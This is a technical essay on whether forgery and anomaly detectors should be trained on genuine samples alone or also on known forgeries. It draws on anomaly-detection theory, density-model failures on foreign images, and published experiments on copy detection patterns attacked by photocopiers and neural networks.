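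How suspicious one input looks relative to another depends on what the forgeries are like. Suppose a measurement averages 0 on genuine samples, with a standard deviation of 1. If forgeries average 2, the best test at a 5% false rejection rate rejects values above 1.64 and catches 64% of them. If they average −2, the best test rejects values below −1.64. Each test catches almost none of the forgeries that the other was built for. A builder who doesn't know the direction can reject everything beyond ±1.96, which catches 52% in either case. No single test is best against both kinds, and this two-sided test detects 12 percentage points fewer forgeries than the best test for each kind.

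### Low density relative to what?

Most one-class methods reject inputs in regions where genuine samples are rare. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows which forgeries this rule is best suited to. A density is always relative to something, as a town's population density is relative to its area. Steinwart and colleagues write $h(x)$ for the density of genuine samples relative to a reference distribution $\mu$, and treat $x$ as anomalous if $h(x)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is a threshold.

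They then turn the problem into ordinary classification. Label the genuine samples as one class, draw artificial points from $\mu$ as the other, and give the two classes weights in the ratio 1 to $\rho$. The probability that a point belongs to the genuine class is

$$P(\text{genuine}\mid x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x)>\rho$. So low-density rejection is the ideal two-class rule for separating genuine samples from forgeries that follow $\mu$. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures, implicitly take $\mu$ to be uniform. They are therefore best suited to forgeries that are equally likely to land anywhere in the space of measurements.

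That assumption depends on which measurement is used. Suppose an inspector measures the diameter $d$ of printed dots on a scale from 0 to 1, and genuine diameters have density $1.5\sqrt d$, so large dots are more common than small ones. Rejecting the 5% with the lowest density means rejecting diameters below 0.14. If the inspector records the area $a=d^2$ instead, the density becomes $0.75\,a^{-1/4}$, which is lowest for large dots, so the same rule applied to the same dots rejects diameters above 0.97. The result changes because forgeries spread evenly over areas include many more large dots than forgeries spread evenly over diameters.

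*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this point in general. The problem remains even when the genuine density is known exactly, so more data or a better network can't solve it. The paper recommends stating prior knowledge explicitly. The Neyman–Pearson ratio avoids this problem because changing from diameter to area multiplies $q$ and $p$ by the same factor, but computing the ratio requires a $q$.

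The choice of features matters even more for images. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer to a dog than to other cats in raw pixels. A density over pixels would therefore reject different animals than a density over features such as whiskers and pupils. Using a neural network's embedding is also a choice of features, even though nobody specified them explicitly.

Supporters of one-class training can fairly argue that a uniform reference is a much weaker assumption than a collection of known forgeries. It spreads forgeries in every direction, so the boundary surrounds the genuine class and excludes the counterfeit tablets measuring −6 that a two-class rule accepts. The argument holds when the features put forgeries well away from genuine samples. Chemists have reason to expect this of near-infrared spectra, but there is less reason to expect it of a photograph's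 pixels or a general-purpose embedding.

The artificial points also let a builder compare one-class detectors without any forgeries. Steinwart and colleagues did this with 16 months of network traffic from one computer, using 12 features for each hour. Their measure combined the share of hours of real traffic that a detector flagged with the share of random points it accepted. A Gaussian mixture and a classifier trained on artificial points both did much better than the one-class support vector machine.

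However, a detector can do well on this measure and badly on real attacks. If $\mu$ is the distribution of real attacks and $\rho$ matches how common they are, the method makes the fewest possible errors. Otherwise, Steinwart and colleagues warn, it may classify real attacks very poorly. Without labelled attacks, the builder has to guess both $\mu$ and $\rho$.

### A game between the builder and the forger

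El-Yaniv and Nisenson ask what a builder can guarantee when the forger chooses the forgeries. They first assume that the builder knows the genuine distribution perfectly, which removes errors due to limited data. There are $N$ possible inputs, and input $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of genuine samples. They leave out inputs that never occur among genuine samples, since the builder can reject those without rejecting any genuine samples.

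The builder chooses a rejection function $r$, where $r(i)$ is the probability of rejecting input $i$. The forger, who may know both $p$ and $r$, then chooses an attacking distribution $q$ from an allowed set $\mathcal Q$. The builder wants to catch as many forgeries as possible in the worst case, while rejecting no more than a share $\delta$ of genuine samples:

$$\max_r\ \min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,r(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,r(i)\le\delta$$

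If the forger can submit anything, the best choice is the input with the lowest rejection probability. That probability can't be higher than the average over genuine samples, which is at most $\delta$, so no rule can guarantee catching more than a share $\delta$ of forgeries. Rejecting at random with probability $\delta$, whatever the input, reaches that limit, but when $\delta$ is 5% it lets 95% of forgeries pass. A rule that always gives the same answer for the same input can't guarantee catching any forgeries, because the forger can submit something that it accepts.

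A builder who allowed for every possible forger could guarantee no better results than tossing a biased coin, which is the clearest argument against the claim that one-class training assumes nothing about forgeries. Real detectors do better because real forgers have limits. For example, a counterfeiter who wants a tablet with a particular spectrum still has to manufacture it.

Random rejection can beat a fixed rule against a limited forger too. Suppose inputs A and B each make up 5% of genuine samples and input C makes up 90%. The forger can copy C only half the time and otherwise produces A or B. If the builder may reject at most 5% of genuine samples, a fixed rule can reject A or B but not both, so the forger uses the other one and always gets in. A builder who rejects A and B half the time each stays within the limit and catches 25% of forgeries. However, the game allows only one attempt.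 If an app allowed three, a forger with a 50% chance of rejection on each attempt would get in 87.5% of the time.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson express the forger's limits as a minimum gap between the two distributions. One measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(q\,\Vert\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}\ \ge\ \Lambda$$

A forger who always submits the same input has a divergence of 2.3 bits if that input makes up 20% of genuine samples, and 4.3 bits if it makes up 5%. If the minimum divergence $\Lambda$ is 3 bits, a forger using the 20% input has to mix in rarer ones. Such a minimum suits a forger who can't watch genuine users and so doesn't know which inputs are common. Unless the forger can submit only the input the builder rejects least, the best attack needs at most two inputs, one common and one rare. A linear program then finds the builder's best rule.

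In simulations with 50 possible inputs and a 5% budget, random rules let through significantly fewer forgeries than fixed ones until the gap became large. Neither kind was effective when the gap was small. Even a seemingly large gap may not help. In one of the paper's examples, one input makes up 20% of genuine samples, sixteen others make up 5% each, and the builder can't beat random rejection even with a required gap of 3 bits.

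Low-density rejection is the best fixed rule if the forger has enough options. For every attack that favours a common input over a rarer one, the forger must have another that favours the rarer one by at least as much. The forger must also be able to swap the shares of two equally common inputs. Requiring a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies both conditions.

Forgeries can easily violate these assumptions. Suppose three inputs make up 6%, 9% and 85% of genuine samples, and 1%, 2% and 97% of forgeries. If a fixed rule may reject at most 10% of genuine samples, it can reject either of the first two inputs but not both. Low-density rejection rejects the first and catches 1% of forgeries, but rejecting the second would catch 2%. These forgeries are more concentrated on common inputs than the genuine samples are. El-Yaniv and Nisenson expect this of an intruder who has spied on legitimate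 users and copies their most common behavior.

A builder therefore needs some idea of how forgeries differ from genuine samples. The paper suggests measuring how much biometric patterns differ between people, or using a few known forgeries to estimate the minimum gap between forgeries and genuine samples. The second option makes only modest use of forgeries, since it uses their distance from genuine samples but assumes nothing about the direction in which they differ.

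For continuous measurements, the paper reduces the one-class problem to two classes, much as Steinwart and colleagues do:

1. Divide the space into a grid and mark every cell that contains a genuine training sample.
2. Create artificial points by repeatedly picking a marked cell at random and then a random position inside it.
3. Train a classifier to separate the genuine samples from these points.
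4. Set the threshold so that it rejects the desired share of genuine samples, and also reject anything outside the marked cells.

As the amount of data grows and the cells shrink, the result approaches low-density rejection. Restricting the points to marked cells avoids wasting them on empty space. But the method needs enough samples to fill the cells, which is infeasible with many features. Splitting each of 100 features into just two intervals gives about $10^{30}$ cells, so practically every training sample would be alone in its cell.

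### A worked example with 100 features

A larger invented example shows what each kind of training would miss. Genuine inputs have 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They might describe the fine variation in brightness across a photograph. The density at a point depends only on the sum of the squared features:

$$p(x)\propto e^{-S/2},\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{100}x_j^2$$

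For genuine inputs, $S$ averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. Density falls as $S$ grows, so a one-class detector set to reject 5% of genuine inputs rejects any input with $S$ above 124.

One forgery method smooths away detail, so each feature has a variance of only 0.25. These forgeries have $S$ near 25, and the detector accepts them all. They score as more genuine than nearly any genuine input because they lie closer to the centre. Another method adds noise, so each feature has a variance of 4 and $S$ is near 400. The detector catches all of these forgeries.

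Now suppose another builder has examples of the smooth forgeries and trains a two-class test. If the two classes are equally common, the ideal log-odds of forgery are

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=69.3-1.5\,S$$

so a small $S$ indicates a forgery. Rejecting 5% of genuine inputs puts the threshold at 78, and the test rejects anything below it. It catches every smooth forgery and accepts every noisy one. At $S=400$ the log-odds are about −531, the same misplaced confidence as with the counterfeit tablets.

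A two-sided test rejects inputs with $S$ below 74 or above 130, which again excludes 5% of genuine inputs. It catches both kinds of forgery, and the builder can set both limits without seeing either kind. This counts in favour of one-class training, because the smooth forgeries evade low-density rejection but not every test built from genuine samples alone.

None of the three tests detects a third kind of forgery. Its features have the correct variance of 1, but they come in 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair. The average of $S$ is still 100, and only its spread is slightly larger.

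| Test | Rejects when $S$ is | Smooth forgeries caught | Noisy forgeries caught | Correlated forgeries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density rejection | above 124 | almost none | almost all | about 1 in 10 |
| Two-class test trained on smooth forgeries | below 78 | almost all | almost none | about 1 in 10 |
| Two-sided test | below 74 or above 130 | almost all | almost all | about 1 in 8 |

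The correlated forgeries are easy to catch with a test designed to detect the correlation. The test multiplies the two features in each pair and adds up the 50 products. The total averages 0 for genuine inputs (standard deviation 7) and 40 for correlated forgeries (standard deviation 9). Rejecting totals above 12 catches nearly all the correlated forgeries but accepts every smooth forgery.

The builder could run many tests, but their false rejection rates could add up to no more than 5%. The hybrid builder in the earlier example, who knew which measurement to check, caught 98% of the forgeries that shifted it by 4. A builder who has to check 100 features separately can allow each check a false rejection rate of only 0.05%, which lowers detection to about 70%. There are also 4,950 pairs of features that might have the wrong correlation, as well as more complicated patterns.

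### Foreign images that score as likelier than the training images

The smooth forgeries have a counterpart in real image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Glow is a flow, a reversible network that can calculate the exact density it assigns to an image. A density-based detector would need Glow to assign lower densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

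| Training images | Familiar test images | Foreign test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

*Average bits per dimension, from Nalisnick and colleagues. A lower number means a higher density.*

The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored house numbers higher than CIFAR-10 photographs by about 1.1 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in each image. The house numbers also scored higher with two other common kinds of density model, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. Of all the images Nalisnick and colleagues tried on the CIFAR-10 model, those of a single flat colour scored highest, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 photographs higher.

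A flow maps an image $x$ to a set of hidden values $f(x)$ and computes

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the second term measures how much the mapping stretches the space around $x$. At first this term looked responsible, because house numbers had slightly lower densities among the hidden values but much larger stretching terms. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the house numbers still scored higher.

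Their explanation starts from the fact that the two collections have similar average pixel values, while house numbers vary less around those averages. If the means are equal, the difference in average log-density between foreign images and training images is roughly

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\bigl[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{foreign}}-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\bigr]$$

where $x_0$ is the shared mean and each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so a collection with less variance gets a higher average score. In the example with 100 features, the formula gives smooth forgeries an advantage of $\tfrac12\times100\times0.75=37.5$. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the house numbers as a set that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They tested the idea by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the scores of both collections. The formula is only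 an approximation, and their detailed analysis applies only to flows with constant stretching.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a two-sided test as a remedy. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be one that the model would practically never produce, because random samples form a shell around it. The test therefore accepts an input only if

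$$\bigl|-\log p(x)-H\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training samples. The builder sets $\varepsilon$ using held-out genuine samples. In the 100-feature example, this is a test of whether $S$ is close to 100.

The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of collections varied drastically from one model to another. The 2019 paper assumes no knowledge of the foreign data and acknowledges that the test can't be relied on when typical foreign inputs fall among the model's typical inputs. The correlated forgeries come close to this case, since most of them have an ordinary $S$.

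Typicality may not be the whole explanation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, another family of density models, give these foreign images lower scores, even though their densities for them can be inaccurate. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models is Sensitive to Prior Distribution Choice* (2019) links the scores to the designer's choice of distribution for the model's hidden values. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that the failure is most common when the foreign images are "simpler" than the training images.

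These experiments used pictures of different subjects, not forgeries, and a fake face resembles a real face much more than a house number resembles a horse. Still, copying and image generation can both remove fine detail, so a forgery could realistically score as too normal. AEROBLADE relies on this pattern when it treats an unusually small reconstruction error as a sign of forgery.

Other remedies compare the model's density with that of a second model. Ren and colleagues, as described in the typicality paper, train the second model on deliberately perturbed versions of the training images. This is again a Neyman–Pearson ratio, with perturbed images in place of the unknown forgeries, so the choice of perturbation becomes an assumption about what forgeries look like. Such choices can fail, as Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic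 Generative Models*, where methods that train an extra network on perturbed images missed certain foreign collections. They instead derive a likelihood ratio from a single model, with no artificial outliers, and report that it works better across varied changes to an image.

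## How both methods fare as copies of printed security codes improve

There is a physical reason to expect forged copy detection patterns to differ from originals in a particular way. The manufacturer generates a random grid of black and white dots, called the template, and prints it on its packaging but keeps the file. Ink spreads on paper, so black dots grow, and a white dot surrounded by black ones may close up. This effect, known as dot gain, varies randomly from dot to dot. The camera that photographs the label then adds blur and noise. A counterfeiter without the file has to scan a printed code, work out which dots were black and print the result, so the pattern is degraded twice. An authenticator can compare a photographed label with the stored template and reject it if too much detail is missing.

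The second round of losses can be small, though, because some office copiers clean up the dots and a neural network can recover most of the template from a good scan. Both one-class and supervised training have given perfect or nearly perfect results on some copies, so the important question is whether either still works on better ones.

### Four kinds of photocopy

Taran and colleagues printed 300 different codes on an HP Indigo 5500, an industrial printer, and photographed them with an iPhone XS in ordinary room light. To imitate an inexperienced counterfeiter, they then copied every code on two office machines, a Ricoh and a Samsung, using white and grey paper on each, for a total of 1,200 copies. The Ricoh processes the shapes it copies, so the dots in its copies spread about as much as those in the originals. The Samsung's copies are visibly darker and cruder.

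Researchers trained a two-class network on originals plus either all four kinds of copy or only one. They used 40% of the data for training and 50% for testing, and repeated this five times with different random splits.

| Copies in training | Originals rejected | Ricoh, white | Ricoh, grey | Samsung, white | Samsung, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ricoh, white | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
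| Ricoh, grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung, white | 0 | 99.43 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung, grey | 0 | 99.29 | 99.86 | 0 | 0 |

*Error rates in percent, from Taran and colleagues. The last four columns give the share of each kind of copy accepted.*

A network trained on the closer copies also caught the cruder ones, but a network trained on the cruder copies accepted nearly all the closer ones. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a measure of ink spread averages 0 on originals, 2 on Ricoh copies and 10 on Samsung copies. A network trained on Samsung copies can put its boundary at 5 without making any mistakes in training, but it will then accept every Ricoh copy. A network trained on Ricoh copies has to put the boundary near 1, which catches both kinds of copy.

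A builder who had only the Samsung copies would have had no warning of the problem, because the network made no errors on originals or on Samsung copies, even those on the paper colour missing from training. A leave-one-attack-out test that treated each paper colour as a separate type of attack could therefore have given an excellent result. To discover the problem, the builder would have had to leave all the copies from one copier out of training.

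These results suggest that a builder using supervised training should look for the best available copies before collecting more kinds of poor ones. But a counterfeiter may still make a better copy than any in the collection.

### Rebuilding the template and the photograph

Taran and colleagues also built a one-class system with two networks. The first, $g$, estimates the template $t$ from a photograph $x$, and the second, $f$, rebuilds the photograph from that estimate. In its basic form, training minimises

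$$\lVert t-g(x)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-f(g(x))\rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second error. The full version adds two further networks, which push the estimated templates and rebuilt photographs to look like real ones as a group.

To check a label, the system takes these steps:

1. Estimate the template from the photograph and count how many dots differ from the stored template.
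2. Rebuild the photograph from the estimate and measure how far it is from the real one.
3. Give both errors to a one-class support vector machine, which has learned what pairs of errors originals produce.

The two errors complement each other. A copy that has lost dots should give a poor estimate of the template. A copy with nearly all its dots right may still have the wrong ink spread. The second network has seen only originals, so it should rebuild the copy with the ink spread of an original.

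In a longer account published in 2023, Taran and colleagues showed how much each part contributes. With the template error alone, the system caught every Samsung copy but accepted 6% to 8% of the Ricoh copies. Training the two networks together lowered that rate to between 1% and 1.6%, and checking both errors against fixed limits lowered it to about 0.28%. The support vector machine lowered it to zero but rejected 0.28% of originals. With the two further networks, the system rejected 0.14% of originals and still accepted no copies.

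That 0.14% amounts to one original rejected in about 700 trials. The choice of setup mattered, since one of the five that Taran and colleagues compared rejected 41% of originals on average. But the best setup also had the lowest false rejection rate, so a builder could have picked it without any copies. The false acceptance rate of zero is imprecise because each run tested only about 150 copies of each kind. A detector that catches all 150 could still have a true false acceptance rate of up to 2%, at 95% confidence.

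For photocopies, the one-class system did about as well as a supervised network trained on the closer copies, and far better than one trained on the cruder copies. Taran and colleagues left the study of copies made with machine learning to later work.

### Copies made with a neural network

Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) gave the counterfeiter much better tools in *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*. Manufacturers had assumed nobody could accurately copy their codes, which use the smallest dots the printers can make, about 0.03 millimetres across. The counterfeiter trains a network on pairs of templates and their printed codes, then uses it to recover the template from a genuine label. Anyone with access to a similar printer can easily make these pairs by generating random templates, printing them and scanning the results.

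Chaban and colleagues printed 720 templates on two industrial printers, an HP Indigo 5500 and a newer 7600. Each template has 228 by 228 dots, half of them black on average. They recovered the templates from the prints with the network and reprinted each one on both machines, which gave four kinds of copy. The network gets 6% to 8% of the dots wrong, or 3,000 to 4,000 per code, while a simple brightness cutoff gets 18% to 20% wrong, or about 10,000.

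Their authenticator is simpler than Taran and colleagues'. It converts a scan to black and white, compares it with the template using four standard similarity measures, and passes the four scores to a support vector machine. They trained one-class and two-class versions for each printer, then tested every version on codes from both printers.

| Training data | Same printer: originals rejected | Same printer: copies accepted | Other printer: originals rejected | Other printer: copies accepted |
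|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5500 originals | 10.9 | 26.4 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| 7600 originals | 9.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 |
| 5500 originals and copies | 2.9 | 2.3 | 47.7 | 3.9 |
| 7600 originals and copies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 90.4 |

*Error rates in percent, from Chaban and colleagues. The copies used in training came off the same printer as the originals. The tests also include copies reprinted on the other machine.*

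One-class authentication was unreliable even for codes from the printer it was trained on. For the 5500, it accepted about a quarter of the copies and rejected a tenth of the originals. The setting $\nu=0.01$ should have left only about 1% of the training codes outside the boundary, but with just 144 training codes, the boundary fitted new originals much less well. The 5500 also printed unevenly, and Chaban and colleagues found a small group of its originals whose scores lay apart from the rest. A one-class model must either reject such originals or widen its boundary to include them, which makes it more likely to accept copies.

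Supervised training did better on copies from the same printer as its training copies, as expected when the builder has examples of the same attack. Chaban and colleagues still judged its best result, with both error rates near 0.2%, too poor for large-scale industrial use.

Both kinds of training failed when the printer changed. The one-class models rejected practically every genuine code from the other machine. A company that opened a second factory would quickly hear about this from its customers. The two-class model trained on the 7600 accepted 95% of the genuine codes from the 5500, but it also accepted 90% of their copies. The company might not notice this failure for a long time, because few customers would complain.

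These results don't show that every one-class method fails on machine-learned copies, because four standard similarity measures may miss differences that a trained network would detect. Taran and colleagues' photocopy tests support this, since a one-class support vector machine using two simple similarity measures had relatively high error rates on copies that their trained networks caught.

### A diffusion model of genuine codes

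In July 2026, Atoki and colleagues tested learned one-class methods on Chaban and colleagues' codes. The test used 144 originals from each printer and 144 copies of each of the four kinds. The methods included Atoki and colleagues' own diffusion model, trained on originals from both printers, and an adapted version of Taran and colleagues' system.

They also adapted a method from *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns* (Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy, 2024). The method uses a network trained on about 40 originals to predict how a template will look once printed, then compares the label with that prediction. This removes the predictable effects of printing from the comparison.

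| Method | 5500 originals rejected | 7600 originals rejected | Copies of 5500 codes accepted | Copies of 7600 codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Taran and colleagues | 8.3 | 0.7 | 42.2 | 1.0 |
| Adapted from Chaban and colleagues, 2024 | 4.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion model | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

*Error rates in percent, from Atoki and colleagues, with the two kinds of copy for each printer averaged.*

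The system that had accepted no photocopies now accepted 21.6% of copies on average, and 51% of those made by running codes from the 5500 through the 7600. Better copies may be only part of the cause, because the dots were much smaller than in 2021, the images came from a scanner instead of a phone, and Atoki and colleagues reduced the system's output to a single score with one threshold for both printers. Still, the perfect result from 2021 applied only to the photocopies in that test and could not be used to predict how the method would perform on copies from a trained network.

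The diffusion model accepted 6 of the 576 copies (1.0%) but rejected 29 of the 288 originals (10.1%). Atoki and colleagues argue that this can be a good trade, because an inspector can recheck a rejected label, but nobody rechecks an accepted copy. A company that prints millions of labels might disagree, since most of the labels it checks will be genuine.

During training, the system adds noise to a template, and the network learns to predict that noise with the help of the printed code and a short text naming the printer. It thus learns how templates relate to genuine prints from each machine. To check a label, the system works as follows:

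1. Try the text for each printer and keep the one that lets the network predict the noise best. This identified the right printer for 93% of the 5500 originals and 89% of the 7600 originals.
2. Hide half of the stored template under a checkerboard. Rebuild it with the help of the printed code and measure the error on the hidden squares only.
3. Swap the hidden and visible squares, repeat, and average the two errors.
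4. Reject the label if the average is above the threshold, which is the mean error on held-out originals plus one standard deviation.

Without the checkerboard, the network receives the whole template and can rebuild it well just by copying it. The error might then depend more on the pattern of dots than on print quality. When the squares are hidden, the network must use the printed code, which differs between a copy and an original.

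Masking helped modestly. Without it, the model rejected 13.5% of originals and accepted 0.5% of copies. Masking led it to accept about ten more originals and three more copies. This lowered the average of the two error rates from 7.0% to 5.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the masked version runs from 3.9% to 7.3%, so chance could explain the gain. Using only one of the two passes was clearly worse for security, because the model then accepted 9.9% of copies.

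### One threshold for two printers

Atoki and colleagues required every method to use a single threshold for both printers, and some methods did badly mainly for that reason. One was an earlier one-class detector that gives each code an "energy", a score that should be low for originals. It separated originals from copies well on each printer, but the two printers' scores fell in different ranges. With one threshold, it accepted every copy of a 5500 code and rejected 34% of the 7600 originals. Its AUC for both printers together was only 0.746.

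The diffusion model's scores for the two printers are much easier to compare, but they still differ. It rejected 18.0% of originals from the 5500 printer and only 2.1% of those from the 7600, because scores for the 5500 vary more. It accepted no copies of codes from the 5500, so a looser threshold for that printer might have avoided rejecting many originals while still accepting few copies.

At a fixed threshold, the diffusion model had a large lead over the adapted 2024 method, with the two error rates averaging 5.5% against 10.6%. Its lead on AUC was small, at 0.975 against 0.962. A manufacturer that records which machine printed each label can set a threshold for each machine, and would then have less reason to prefer the diffusion model. A company with many printers and poor records has more to gain from scores that are comparable across printers.

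### What known copies add

The same group had already tried supervised training on these codes. In *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) trained a similar diffusion model on six classes: originals from each of the two printers and the four kinds of copy. The model tries each class's text description and picks the class whose description helps it predict the noise best. A label passes only if the model classifies it as an original from the printer that should have made it.

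This supervised version rejected 4.2% of originals and accepted 0.5% of copies, about half the one-class model's error rates. Training on known copies may not explain the whole difference, because the supervised system also has information about which printer to expect, while the one-class system has to infer it.

The group then trained a model on originals and on copies printed on the same machine as the original, and tested it on the two remaining kinds of copy, which were printed on the other machine. The model accepted none of these unseen copies and rejected 2.4% of originals. This is good evidence that supervised training can handle a new combination of familiar steps. But the unseen copies came from the same template-recovery attack as the known ones, and the model had seen prints from both machines. The full six-class model also had trouble telling such copies apart, mistaking 19%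 of one kind for another. The test is therefore closer to changing the paper in the Ricoh than to replacing the Samsung with the Ricoh, and a more accurate way of recovering templates could still produce copies that the model would accept as genuine.

### Photographing every label at the factory

A better template-recovery network gets fewer dots wrong, and a counterfeiter who recovered the template perfectly could in principle print a code just as the manufacturer does. Comparing labels with the template would then no longer expose forgeries with either training method. However, the ink would still spread differently on each label, so a manufacturer can photograph every label at the factory and later check whether a label is the same physical print as the one in the photograph.

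Chaban and colleagues tested this in 2024 with phones and a new set of copies made by machine learning, which were harder to tell from originals than the 2021 copies. With an iPhone XS and codes printed on the 5500, comparing labels with the template gave an AUC of 0.59. Comparing them with a predicted print gave 0.95, and comparing them with an earlier photograph of the same label gave 1.00. Comparison with earlier photographs also gave 1.00 for nearly every other combination of printer and camera. The exception was 0.97 with an iPhone 12, whose images were hard to align.

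In these tests, the same model of phone took both photographs, but in practice the factory's camera will differ from the customer's phone. Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy (2026), in *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing*, trained a network to convert the factory photograph into the one the customer's phone should produce, using the template as a guide. They tested it on small blocks about 21 dots across.

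| What the label is compared with | Customer has an iPhone XS | Customer has an iPhone 15 Pro Max |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.516 | 0.690 |
| Print predicted from the template | 0.772 | 0.816 |
| Factory photograph from the other phone | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Factory photograph, converted | 0.989 | 0.992 |

*AUC on single blocks with correlation as the score, from Oleksiyuk and colleagues.*

Averaging the scores of several blocks that together covered 9% of the code raised the AUC to about 0.999, so a damaged or partly hidden label could still be usable.

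Oleksiyuk and colleagues justify the second reference with a standard identity from information theory. If $X_1$ is the customer's photograph, $X_2$ the factory's and $T$ the template, then

$$I(X_1;T,X_2)=I(X_1;T)+I(X_1;X_2\mid T)\ \ge\ I(X_1;T)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term of the sum is what the factory photograph reveals about this particular print beyond what the template does, and it can't be negative. The formula guarantees that the second reference can't make an ideal prediction of a genuine label worse. It says nothing about copies, so the evidence that copies fail has to come from experiments like the one above.

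In earlier tests on photocopies, in 2023, Taran and colleagues found that a photograph of the original print was a worse reference than the template when they used simple similarity measures. The two photographs of each label could differ slightly in rotation and lighting, which may have hidden the fine differences in ink, so good alignment seems essential.

The method trains on genuine labels only and compares each new label with a record of one object, so its model of what is genuine is as narrow as possible. This removes much of the need to guess what copies will look like, as long as no counterfeiter can control how ink spreads from dot to dot. The drawback is the cost of photographing every printed label and storing the photographs. The factory camera need not be expensive, since photographs from the old iPhone XS worked almost as well as those from the newer phone.

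## Whether known forgeries help or harm detection of new types

When Taran and colleagues trained a network on close photocopies of printed codes, it also caught nearly all the other photocopies. Experiments in general anomaly detection, where researchers choose which anomalies to label and which to hold back, have had more mixed results. Normal samples stand in for genuine ones in these experiments, and anomalies for forgeries. In some of them, labelling one kind of anomaly cut detection of another by half or more.

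### Measuring the effect on each type

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compare two detectors at the same false rejection rate. Let $s$ be the score from a detector trained on normal samples only, and $s'$ the score from one that also had labelled anomalies. The relative scoring bias is the difference in their detection rates:

$$\xi(s,s')=\text{detection rate of }s'-\text{detection rate of }s$$

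The value is positive if the labels helped detection and negative if they harmed it. Each type of anomaly has its own value, so the same labels can help detection of one type and harm detection of another.

If the scores follow bell curves, the bias is

$$\xi=m-m',\qquad m=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right),\qquad \tau=\mu_0+\sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

$q$ is the share of normal samples that both detectors accept, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The first detector's scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for normal samples, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ for anomalies. Its threshold is $\tau$, and it misses a share $m$ of anomalies. The second detector misses a share $m'$, calculated in the same way from its own scores.

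Suppose normal scores average 0, every standard deviation is 1, and both detectors reject 5% of normal samples, which puts the threshold at $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$. Anomalies of some new type average 2 on the first detector, which misses $\Phi(-0.355)$, or 36%, of them. They average only 1 on the second detector, which misses $\Phi(0.645)$, or 74%. The bias is $0.36-0.74=-0.38$. If they averaged 4 on the second detector instead, it would miss 1%, and the bias would be +0.35.

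Ye and colleagues also prove how many validation samples are needed to estimate the bias to a given accuracy. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the required sample grows quickly when anomalies are rare. They assume that the validation anomalies are a representative sample of the type in question. A builder therefore cannot directly measure the bias for a forgery that nobody has collected, and can only hold back known types from training and test the detector on them.

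### One labelled type at a time

Ye and colleagues pick one class of a dataset as normal and a second as the labelled anomaly, then test six detectors on each remaining class separately. Deep SVDD and an autoencoder learn from normal samples only. The other four also learn from labelled anomalies. Two of these, Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier, extend Deep SVDD, and the other two extend the autoencoder. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of normal samples.

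One dataset contains recordings of cellular radio spectrum, some of which show misuse. The misuse is either a narrowband attack, which looks much like normal use, or a wideband attack, which looks very different. The detectors were trained on 20,000 normal recordings, and those that use labels were also trained on 2,000 recordings of one attack.

| Attack under test | No labelled attacks | Narrowband (10 ms) labelled | Wideband (unblocked) labelled |
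|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3 | 99 | 6 |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2 | 93 | 3 |
| Wideband, blocked | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Wideband, unblocked | 99 | 50 | 100 |

*Share of attacks detected, in percent, from Ye and colleagues. The first column of results is Deep SVDD and the other two are Deep SAD.*

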